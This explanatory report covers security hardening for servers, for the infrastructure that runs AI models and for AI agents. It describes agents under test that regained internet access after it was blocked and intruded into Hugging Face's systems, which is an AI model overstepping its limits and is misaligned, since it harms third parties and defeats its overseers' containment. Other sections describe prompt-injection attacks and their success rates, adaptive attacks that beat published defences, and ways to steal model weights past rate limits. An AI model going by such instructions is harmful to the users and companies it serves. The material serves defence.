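The defender was patching individual flaws from a description of each one, although Huang and colleagues call this hardening. The 90 per cent result represents nine of only ten flaws, so one more failure would have lowered it to 80 per cent. A defence counted as successful whenever the attack failed and the program still worked, even if the attacker was not good enough. The attacker had carried out only seven distinct exploits by the last round, so some of the nine successes may be due more to the attacker's limits than to the repairs.

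The second setting was a guardrail, a filter meant to stop people from getting an AI model to produce forbidden material. An attacking agent kept rewriting its requests until one got through, and the defending agent then added rules to the filter. The filter stopped none of the attacks at first and 45 per cent by the fourth round. The average number of attempts needed for a successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11. Later versions of the filter also did better against attacks from earlier rounds. The filter rarely blocked harmless requests.

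Huang and colleagues also tested the filter on JailbreakBench, a published collection of such requests. It blocked 96 per cent of the sample before the rounds began and 99 per cent afterwards. The original filter therefore did very well against a fixed list but stopped nothing when the attacker could try again. A designer who used the filter's score on the published list as a reward would have seen almost no room for improvement.

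This supports Saghir's first objection, that the defender learns only about attacks its opponent can produce. He points out that log4j and SolarWinds surprised everyone, including professional red teams. Showing that the defence is complete would therefore require showing that the attacker can produce every relevant attack, which is no easier to establish.

His other objections concern the training environment and the scoring. Real networks change after training ends, and simulations leave things out. COHORT, for example, had no Windows computers and no ordinary traffic from hundreds of employees. Designers also have to decide how many points a half-stopped attack is worth. COHORT gave full credit for disrupting any step, and a stricter rule would have changed the winner in some cases.

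The first objection is strongest for systems that try to recognise attacks. Hardening can partly avoid it, because the attacker in a test doesn't have to discover the way in. A designer could give the attacking agent control of the retailer's shop program and reward the defender for limiting what the attacker can do next. Nobody would need to know about log4j to find out that the server can contact any address on the internet. If the defender restricted those connections, the restriction would also limit attackers who got in by methods neither agent had thought of.

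Mozilla did something similar when it let a model assume it already controlled part of Firefox. COHORT's attacks start inside the network for the same reason. The method still misses some harm, such as the theft of customer records through the shop's own web pages.

Frydman and colleagues suggest a good next experiment, which is to have agents harden a network against one attack and then run a different attack on it. The agents have hardened the network if their changes also hinder the second attack. Otherwise, they have done something closer to patching, even though they changed settings instead of code. Until someone runs that test, COHORT's success rates apply only to the attacks the agents had already seen.

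Saghir concludes that this kind of training can make defence "measurably improvable, not verifiably complete". Measurable improvement would be enough to justify using it, since an administrator can't prove completeness either. But neither COHORT nor RvB trained a defender, so they provide little evidence about how much such training could improve defence.

### One engineer in place of a team

AI could save labour even without a specially trained defender. Provos estimated that, for egress control, one engineer with AI help and a good specification could replace a small team. None of these experiments recorded how many hours of human work AI saved, but COHORT gives some idea of which parts now take little labour.

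Engineers can tolerate many bad suggestions when a test environment rejects them automatically, because each attempt costs little. Each COHORT attempt cost an average of $0.47 and took about two minutes. At a success rate of 46.7 per cent, that is roughly $1 for each successful change. The single agent failed far more often but cost $0.09 per attempt, so its successful changes cost slightly less, about $0.84 each. Even filtering at a network device would cost only about $8 per success if each attempt cost the average amount.

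Most of the expense is in the test environment. Frydman and colleagues assume that the organisation already has an accurate copy of its network, but nobody has yet fully automated making such a copy. Someone also has to write tests for every function that matters. COHORT tested only two connections, and the agents broke at least one of them in 12 per cent of attempts. Frydman and colleagues expect engineers to review each change before installing it, so engineers' time becomes a larger share of the cost as the agents get cheaper.

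Hamara and colleagues quote an estimate by SteelCloud, which sells compliance software, that manual work on a STIG takes about 16 hours per server each year. An agent that fixes 73 per cent of the findings will save less than 73 per cent of those hours. The findings it leaves include the disk rules that could cause data loss if applied wrongly, and these will probably take a person longer to fix than a file permission.

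For egress control, an AI agent could read a month of traffic records and draft a list of approved addresses in minutes, which would save a lot of tedious work. But Provos's "good specification" has to state which connections the business needs, so his claim assumes that the company has already done much of the difficult work. His claim is more believable for a company that keeps good records of its systems than for one with old software that nobody understands.

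The experiments probably understate what the best AI systems can do, since COHORT and RvB used small, inexpensive models and SHIELDS mostly used models that anyone can download. A stronger model might place firewall rules correctly far more often, but it would still have no information about a supplier that no document mentions. A proper test of Provos's claim would introduce egress control at several real companies, with and without AI help, and record the engineers' hours and every connection that broke. It would have to last at least three months to include a run of the quarterly report.

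## How is the infrastructure that runs AI models hardened?

Hardening the servers that run AI models is mostly the same as hardening any other server. But much of a trained model's value lies in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. People who build and test models also regularly use things they didn't write, including downloaded models, strangers' datasets and programs that a model has just produced.

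### One deployment from end to end

Suppose the retailer wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. It downloads a model that anyone may use, trains it further on old customer emails, and runs the result on its own machines. The model is trained on a cluster of accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models. An inference server then loads the finished model and answers requests sent through a programming interface (API).

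| Part | What an attacker would want | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customers' details, or a chance to plant examples that change the model's behaviour | Only the training job can read it, and staff record where each file came from |
| Model files | A copy of the weights, or a chance to substitute an altered model | Encryption, few readers, a fingerprint check before loading |
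| Build system | A way to put hostile code into everything the retailer installs | A second person approves changes; downloads come only from approved sources |
| Accelerator cluster | Free computing time, or other jobs' data | A separate network, and a virtual machine for each untrusted job |
| Inference server | Decrypted weights in memory, and customers' questions | No internet connections, no routine staff logins |
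| API | Free use, or enough answers to train an imitation | Login, request limits, minimal output |
| Logs | Everything customers typed, in one place | Separate storage, early deletion, few readers |
| Staff accounts | All of the above | Hardware keys, separate administrator accounts |

A dishonest insider already has some of this access. An engineer who maintains the logs could look up what a neighbour asked, and one who trains the model could copy it to a laptop. Least privilege and requiring a second person's approval help against insiders, but hardware keys don't, because the insider has one.

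Egress control is easier for the inference server than it was for the shop server. The inference server answers questions from the shop program and has no reason to contact anyone on the internet. The build system is harder to restrict because it needs software packages from public collections. A common solution is an internal server that downloads packages and passes them on to the other machines. But that server can reach the internet and every other machine can reach it, so an attacker who takes it over has a way around the firewall.

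For the retailer, losing the logs would probably be worse than losing the weights, since anyone can download the original model. The exception is if the retailer's version has memorised parts of customers' emails. For a laboratory that keeps its best model private, the weights may be the most valuable thing it owns.

### Official guidance

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice called *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024). It is for organisations that run other developers' models on their own premises or in a private cloud. The NSA announced it as support for defence companies and owners of national security systems (NSA, 2024). The advice would cover the retailer's assistant, but not a company that only sends questions to another firm's model.

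Much of the advice would apply to any server. The agencies recommend firewalls with allow lists, phishing-resistant logins, special workstations for administrators, and encryption with the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. They also want one person to be responsible for the security of both the AI system and the organization's other systems, so that a data science team can't run part of the network without oversight.

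Other recommendations are specific to models. An organisation should ask the model's developer for a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. It should inspect a downloaded model in a separate zone before using it elsewhere. It should keep a fingerprint and an encrypted copy of each release, and store the keys separately from the copy. It should also watch for rapid or repetitive requests, which may indicate an automated attack, and have a way to cut off all incoming connections in an emergency.

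NSA and its partners recommend fully evaluating a new version of a model for accuracy, performance and security before putting it into service. Replacing a model can therefore take much longer than updating the operating system it runs on. An owner who releases both together will needlessly delay urgent operating system patches.

The agencies advise logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, which helps investigators after an attack. They also class the logs as sensitive information that needs encryption, because the logs contain whatever users typed. The retailer has to decide how long old conversations are useful enough to justify the risk of keeping them.

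The agencies also accept either hardened containers or virtual machines for running models. Copy Fail shows why the choice matters, since a virtual machine has its own kernel, unlike a container. A container may be adequate for a model that only answers customers' questions. A virtual machine is worth the extra memory when the system runs code from strangers or code written by a model.

The guidance's main weakness is that much of it is hard to test. An auditor can check whether a firewall has an allow list, but not whether an organisation has followed the instruction to "aggressively isolate weight storage", because the agencies don't define how much isolation is enough. They also give dozens of recommendations but say little about which to do first.

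Later documents are meant to be more specific. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification in April 2025 and later turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard has 13 principles, covers a system from design to disposal, and sets separate duties for developers, operators and those who control the data. The retailer can therefore ask a supplier to meet the developer's duties and concentrate on its own.

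In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays for AI, which adapt SP 800-53, its existing catalogue of security controls, to particular uses such as a chat assistant, an AI agent or a developer's own systems. US agencies already have staff and auditors who know that catalogue. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers securing AI systems, defending with AI, and resisting attacks that use AI. The overlays should be more useful to an administrator because they lead to specific controls, while the profile mostly describes outcomes and leaves the method to the organisation.

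### Files that run code when someone loads them

For years, developers using PyTorch, a popular toolkit for training models, usually saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of those instructions can call a function that the file names. The function might delete files or open a network connection. Loading the file may therefore run its author's code with the privileges of the user who loads it.

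Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public collection of models and datasets, developed a safer format called safetensors. A file in this format starts with a description of its contents, and the rest is numbers. A typical entry in the description looks like this:

```
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [4096, 4096],
                   "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]}}
```

The entry describes a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, each two bytes long, which takes up the first 33,554,432 bytes of the data. The loader only has to copy those bytes into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a hostile author would have to exploit a flaw in the loader to run code. Like Gaynor's rule for database queries, this removes a whole class of attack without anyone having to judge whether a file is dangerous.

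Since early 2025, PyTorch has also restricted pickle files by default, refusing to load any that contain more than weights and a few simple types. This is weaker than a format without functions, because the loader still follows instructions in the file, and a mistake in the loader can let a file bypass the restriction. Earlier versions of PyTorch had a flaw that let a file run code even when the user had turned the restriction on.

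Using safe weight files doesn't protect against code in the other files that come with a model. Some models need their own Python code, which the loading software will download and run if the user agrees. Datasets can come with loading programs too. The retailer therefore needs a rule against running downloaded code, whether it comes with weights, datasets or settings files, and a virtual machine for running any exceptions.

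A file that is safe to open can still contain a harmful model, one that its author trained to give bad answers when a certain phrase appears. A fingerprint or digital signature can't detect this, because it only shows that the retailer has the file the author published.

### What changed after the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's systems. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as reporting that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, and operational records of searches. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had found no tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its software packages were clean. Many companies build on files from the site, so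 an altered model could have spread to all of them.

The company first patched the flaws that let a dataset run code on its servers. It also rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had touched, and began replacing others as a precaution. After an intrusion, an owner can rarely be sure which passwords and keys the intruder copied, so replacing only the ones that appear in the logs is risky.

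Other changes would also hinder an attacker who used a different flaw. Hugging Face introduced stricter admission controls, the rules that decide which programs may start on a cluster, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. According to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, it later tightened its network controls, expanded its monitoring and began renewing administrators' access tokens more often, so that stolen tokens soon stop working. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends short-lived credentials, along with least privilege, whether the intruder is a person or a model. Hugging Face's July account doesn't describe the new admission rules, so readers can't judge from it how strict they are.

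For its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on the company's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it, though a small company may not have the hardware to run one.

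OpenAI responded first with patching and then, within a few weeks, with hardening. Early in July, after an outage, its security team blocked a known way to gain higher privileges on a shared internal service, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed, and within days the agents had regained internet access. On 20 July OpenAI hardened the affected research environment. It initially blocked all outbound access from programs there, required each program to run inside a small virtual machine, and cut off the shared service, which it later removed from the environment.

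The second response was stronger in principle because it didn't depend on finding every flaw in the service. But OpenAI also ended the test, so it's unclear from the events of July whether the new restrictions would have stopped the same agents.

The larger redesign follows from a mistake that the retailer could also make with its package server. OpenAI had denied the test machines direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that had connections of their own. The technical report in which OpenAI set out its plans lists these changes:

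- Programs in the research clusters may contact only a small set of approved destinations, and the restriction covers indirect routes through shared services and cloud systems.
- High-risk programs run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the virtual machine and an independent layer around the cluster.
- Neither a program nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network restrictions.
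- Approved connections get monitoring for intrusions, for stolen data and for unusual volumes of traffic.
- OpenAI's own models regularly test whether the restrictions still work.

The rule against programs changing their own restrictions is easy to overlook. If software on a server can edit the firewall's list of approved addresses, an intruder who controls that software can add any address to it. Regular tests catch settings that have changed from their intended values.

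Some of this was still unfinished at the end of August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, while other work needed further upgrades. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". A laboratory in a hurry will be tempted to loosen such controls for the same reason that the German municipalities avoided hardening.

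In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar calls the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He draws three lessons for other companies: block methods of exploitation as well as patch individual flaws, protect identities, and leave fewer paths between sensitive systems and the internet. The article appears on the site of Sophos, which sells security products, but none of this advice requires a particular product. OpenAI's redesign supports the last lesson most directly, because much of the redesign removes such paths.

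His claim that existing detections caught the attack is less convincing. Hugging Face did detect it, but OpenAI connected its own agents with the intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it publicly. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed disallowed internet access in late May. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved that monitoring for the investigation, with hindsight, so this doesn't show how well the system would detect something unfamiliar.

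### Which thieves should the defences stop?

OpenAI also had to protect the weights of the research model involved. It shut the model down, moved saved versions into restricted storage, deleted copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys ("rekeying"). Stolen weights are unusually hard to recover from because a company can't cancel them as it would a stolen password. A thief who has them can keep running the model and train away its refusals.

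Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research institute RAND, identify 38 ways to attack the security of weights. They define five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
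| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The first two levels mostly require good ordinary security, such as prompt updates, strong logins, and keeping weights off staff laptops. At Level 3 a laboratory has to treat its own staff as possible thieves. It needs to keep the weights in a few monitored places, reduce the number of people who can read them, and restrict the interfaces through which everyone else uses the model. Nevo and colleagues recommend that laboratories soon take these steps, start a programme to detect dishonest insiders, and have skilled outsiders test their security.

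To defend against the most capable states, they propose more drastic measures, including physical limits on how fast data can leave, completely isolated networks, and special hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers. They don't expect laboratories to reach Level 5 quickly or without help from government security agencies.

The levels are expert judgements, and nobody has tested them by having 100 professionals try to steal a model. The figures for staff and money also assume human attackers. The July agents divided up work and shared discoveries without anyone directing them, and OpenAI now advises organisations not to assume that human attention and coordination will limit an attack. If agents can do the work of ten specialists, one person may be able to carry out an attack that once required a criminal group, and a laboratory would need stronger defences to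 stay at the same level.

A business that rents an AI platform's machines depends on the platform's hardening as well as its own. According to Clubic, Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open models for others, disclosed that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights. The security company Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms that reported an intrusion in October 2026.

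### Measures that protect the weights

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies of the model. A laboratory may keep saved versions from different stages of training, as well as copies for researchers, for testing, and for each region where it has customers. Each location has its own administrators and backups, and mistakes can happen at any of them. If a laboratory has 40 locations, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure a year, the chance of at least one exposure that year is about 33 per cent. With five locations, it is about 5 per cent. Real locations share staff and software, so the risks aren't independent, but forgotten copies still give a thief more places to look.

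Narrow interfaces let people use a model without being able to read its file. A researcher measuring how often the model makes arithmetic mistakes can send it questions and receive answers. NSA and its partners advise that an API should return only the data a task needs, partly because extra detail can help someone reconstruct information about the model. When research requires the model's internal numbers, the researcher can run an approved program inside the protected area and take out only the results. This is slower, and somebody has to review the program.

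Two-person approval protects against a single dishonest employee or a single stolen account. NSA and its partners recommend it for access to model weights. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege. It fails if one administrator can edit the list of approvers, and it gradually fails if approvers receive so many requests that they approve them without reading. If fewer tasks require access to the weights, approvers can examine each request more easily.

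Encryption protects weights in storage, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them in memory to run the model, where an administrator with full control might copy them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by having the processor keep a program's memory encrypted or otherwise inaccessible to the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor also produces a signed statement of which software it has loaded, and the weights' owner's key server releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list.

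Confidential computing lets a laboratory run its model in somebody else's data centre without trusting every administrator there. It doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that reveals the weights. It also depends on the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors, so the building still needs locks and guards.

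### Limiting how fast data can leave

A company can't hide a large model in an ordinary amount of outgoing traffic, and neither can a thief. An outbound rate limit uses the size of the weights against anyone trying to steal them:

```
time to copy = size of the weights in bits / bits allowed out per second
```

Copying one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

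Slowing the transfer of a stolen model helps only if somebody notices the theft before it finishes. The intruders in the Hugging Face case moved between internal clusters over a weekend. Over a 60-hour weekend, an attacker limited to 100 megabits a second could take 2.7 terabytes, nearly three copies of the model. At 1 megabit a second, the attacker would have 27 gigabytes, less than 3 per cent of the model, when the staff returned on Monday.

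A strict bandwidth limit is practical for a small text service. One megabit a second is 125,000 bytes a second. If a token takes about four bytes, that is enough for roughly 31,000 tokens a second, or about 600 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each, before counting the extra data that network connections need. A service that sends images or video would need far more.

Large services are harder to protect because they have to send much more data. Answering 100,000 people at once at the same speed takes about 160 megabits a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the terabyte in about 14 hours. The provider can allow that much traffic only on the route that carries answers to customers and set very low limits everywhere else. A thief would then have to disguise the weights as customers' answers, which is harder but still possible.

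The owner also has to limit the total transfer rate across all clusters. If ten clusters each hold a copy of the file and each can send out 1 megabit a second, an intruder who controls all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in a little over nine days. Keeping fewer copies also makes rate limits more effective.

Some thefts get around the limit or need much less time:

- **Compressed copies.** Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces a terabyte to 250 gigabytes, usually at some cost in quality. At 1 megabit a second, the copy takes about 23 days instead of 93.
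- **Partial copies.** Developers often store the results of further training in a small add-on file. If the retailer's add-on is 1 gigabyte, it leaves in a little over two hours, and the thief can download the rest of the model legally.
- **Small secrets.** Source code, training methods and access keys are tiny compared with the weights.
- **Removal of hardware.** A terabyte fits on a memory card. Encrypted drives, disabled ports and searches at the door help against this, and a network limit doesn't.
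- **Imitation.** A competitor can collect the model's answers through the ordinary API and train another model on them without ever touching the weights.

An intruder who steals an administrator's account may also be able to raise the limit. This is a good reason to limit the connection physically, as Nevo and colleagues propose, because nobody can speed up a slow cable remotely.

### What laboratories claim and who has checked

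The leading laboratories describe their security so differently that they are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. The list may have been accurate, but an outsider couldn't tell from it how well any particular network was protected. OpenAI's August report is much more informative because it connects each change with something that went wrong.

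Anthropic gave more detail about how it protects model weights in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter standard called ASL-3. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights, allowlisting of programs on staff computers, and limits on outbound bandwidth. The standard wasn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 instead uses RAND's scale, and recommends Level 2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to Level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These levels are targets for models that reach those capabilities, so they don't show how Google protects its current models.

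It would be more useful to know how many people can read the weights, how many copies exist, and how long it would take to transfer a complete copy out of the system. Laboratories have some reason to keep alarm thresholds secret, but less reason to hide that two people must approve access, because Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design holds that a good protection should still work when attackers know about it.

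Outsiders have checked parts of OpenAI's account of what happened in July. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its understanding of the events, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently examined the models' behaviour. Neither check was a test of whether the redesigned network can contain an agent. Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists to investigate the intrusion and review its security policies, but its July disclosure was its own account.

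Commercial certifications provide another partial check. For a SOC 2 report, which many technology companies obtain, an accounting firm examines whether a company has suitable controls and, in the more thorough version, whether they operated over several months. This can reveal lapses, such as managers never reviewing a list of administrators, but it doesn't show that the controls would stop a skilled thief.

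The NSA and its partners recommend that external experts run penetration tests on an AI system before it goes into service. A laboratory could use such a test to check whether its model weights can be stolen, by placing a dummy file of the same size in the protected storage and giving the testers control of one inference server. It could then publish how much of the file they extracted before somebody stopped them. It could also repeat the test with a staff member helping the testers, to see whether the defences work against an insider.

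## How are AI agents hardened against hostile instructions?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. If a company gives an agent access to its files and the agent follows instructions from strangers, the company can have an insider problem even if all its employees are honest. Suppose the retailer's manager uses an agent as an assistant. It reads her email, and it can open private files on the company's drive and send messages in her name.

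Suppose the manager asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. One message looks like an enquiry from a supplier but contains an instruction for the assistant to send the customer list to an outside address. If the assistant does so, the attacker gets the list without exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or deceiving the manager. This is called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an AI model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Egress control wouldn't stop it, because the list leaves through the company's own mail server, which must be able to send mail outside the company.

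### Instructions and data in one stream of text

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the text of every email as a single sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from joining trusted and untrusted text. Database programmers solved their version with the parameterised query, in which a question mark holds a place for data, but language models have no equivalent. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse".

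Developers can put markers around the email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers and that instruction are also text, and their effect depends on the model's training. The line between data and instructions isn't always clear to people either. If the manager says "do what Ana asks in her email", the assistant is supposed to follow instructions in that email, though presumably not all of them.

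### Training the model against attacks

Developers can train the model to ignore hostile instructions, or filter them out before the model reads them. Companies that sell agents often call this hardening. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can view pages, click and type for the user.

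OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a second model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model proposes a hostile text, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model can revise its text several times before making a final attempt. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they can't see the agent's reasoning.

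In one case, the attacking model placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent against the most successful attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

This process resembles patching more than hardening in the narrow sense. Somebody finds a way in, the developer changes the model, and users receive an update. Training can do more than a patch if the model also learns to resist similar attacks. But OpenAI doesn't give success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much that happened. The company says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

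### What a small failure rate means

Suppose training reduces the chance that any one hostile email succeeds to 1 per cent. An attacker can send a hundred of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

```
1 - 0.99^100 = 63 per cent
```

The attacker could also send one email to each of a hundred companies and rob whichever one has an assistant that obeys it. Willison therefore argues that stopping 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in security, where the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1 per cent.

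Real attempts aren't independent, and published tests give some idea of how much that matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. Some situations probably resist nearly every attempt while others give way easily, so repetition helps the attacker less than the formula predicts. It still helps a great deal. (The second 63 per cent is a coincidence.)

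Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for several models when the attacker has up to 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, more often than fifteen attempts against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2 per cent could still produce no successes in 129. The figures come from Anthropic's own system card, a document developers publish with a new model, although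 Gray Swan designed the general test.

Results also depend heavily on where the agent works, so a test in one environment can badly understate the risk in another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with added safeguards.

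Added safeguards can also make a large difference. Anthropic reports that in its browser tests, improved safeguards reduced the share of individual attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, so the chance of at least one success in a given environment could be well above 1.4 per cent.

### Attackers who study the defence

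Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks shows only how well it handles that list. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods that adapted after each failure. Some of the defences were meant to prevent prompt injection, and others to stop users from obtaining forbidden material. For most of the defences, the originally reported success rate for attackers was near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

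The defences failed in much the same way whatever technique they used. Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate the user's request from other text, let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks but over 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through 2 per cent of the fixed attacks and 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. Three of the four filters failed against more than 90 per cent of attacks, and the fourth failed against 71 per cent. A competition with over 500 human participants also produced successful attacks in every case the organisers evaluated.

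The attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and their automatic attacker could see a filter's confidence score after each attempt to get past it. Someone emailing the retailer's manager would usually learn only whether the customer list arrived. The 90 per cent figure therefore isn't a forecast of how often such emails will work, but it does show that the near-zero rates in the original papers were no evidence of safety against a determined attacker.

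Filters can also miss attacks that read like normal business, because they often look for wording that openly tries to override instructions. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which such attacks evaded standard detectors over 90 per cent of the time, and one widely used filter, Llama Guard 3, caught none. A stricter filter would catch more of them but would also block real letters from suppliers. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' guardrail did almost perfectly on a published list but poorly against an attacker who could try again.

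### Planning before reading

The other response is to limit what hostile instructions can achieve, on the assumption that some will get through. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this by planning the whole task before any model reads untrusted text. It extends Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models with different privileges.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to reply to the latest email from a supplier and attach the October price list. CaMeL turns this into a short program, something like:

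```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the supplier's address", email)
prices  = open_file("October price list")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=prices)
```

The work proceeds in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and writes the program. It never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and calls the tools.
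3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and has to return the kind of value the program expects, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, and so does anything the program derives from it.
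5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy. For sending email, the policy might require a trusted recipient or the manager's approval.

The hostile email can't make this assistant send the customer list, because the program has no line that opens that list and the quarantined model can't add one. The email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of the supplier's. With only the two models, the assistant would then send the price list to the attacker. CaMeL's labels prevent this by marking the address as coming from an untrusted source, so the interpreter stops to ask the manager. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which analyses such designs mathematically, gives a similar example in which the injected text can't alter the message's subject or body, and the recipient's address keeps its untrusted label.

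Unlike a trained model's resistance, this protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the hostile text is, but it does require the separation to be complete. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, found a leak in a test where CaMeL had to book a restaurant. The program failed while handling a review, and the interpreter sent the planning model an error message so that it could fix the program. The message quoted the review, including a hostile instruction, which the planning model wrote into the new program. The flaw was in the implementation rather than the design, and a developer can close this leak by removing untrusted text from error messages.

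CaMeL rules out tasks in which the plan depends on what the assistant reads. The manager can't say "deal with whatever my suppliers are asking for", because the planner can't write that program without knowing what the suppliers want. It can include steps for predictable cases, such as filing a message if it is an invoice, but not for an unusual question from a supplier. CaMeL also can't guarantee that an answer is true. If the manager asks for a summary of an email, the sender can still cause the quarantined model to return a false one.

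Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The retailer could use it to require every plan to include an approval step before sending a private file outside the company. CaMeL's ordinary policies check one tool call at a time, so they might not reject the plan until the last step, after the assistant has done most of the work. CaMeLoT can return a description of the problem to the planning model, which then tries to repair the plan. The check handles loops conservatively and may reject some safe plans.

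### Two properties out of three

A company that can't rebuild its agent can apply a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

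Meta's Agents Rule of Two generalises Willison's earlier warning about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication. If a task needs all three capabilities the rule covers, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*).

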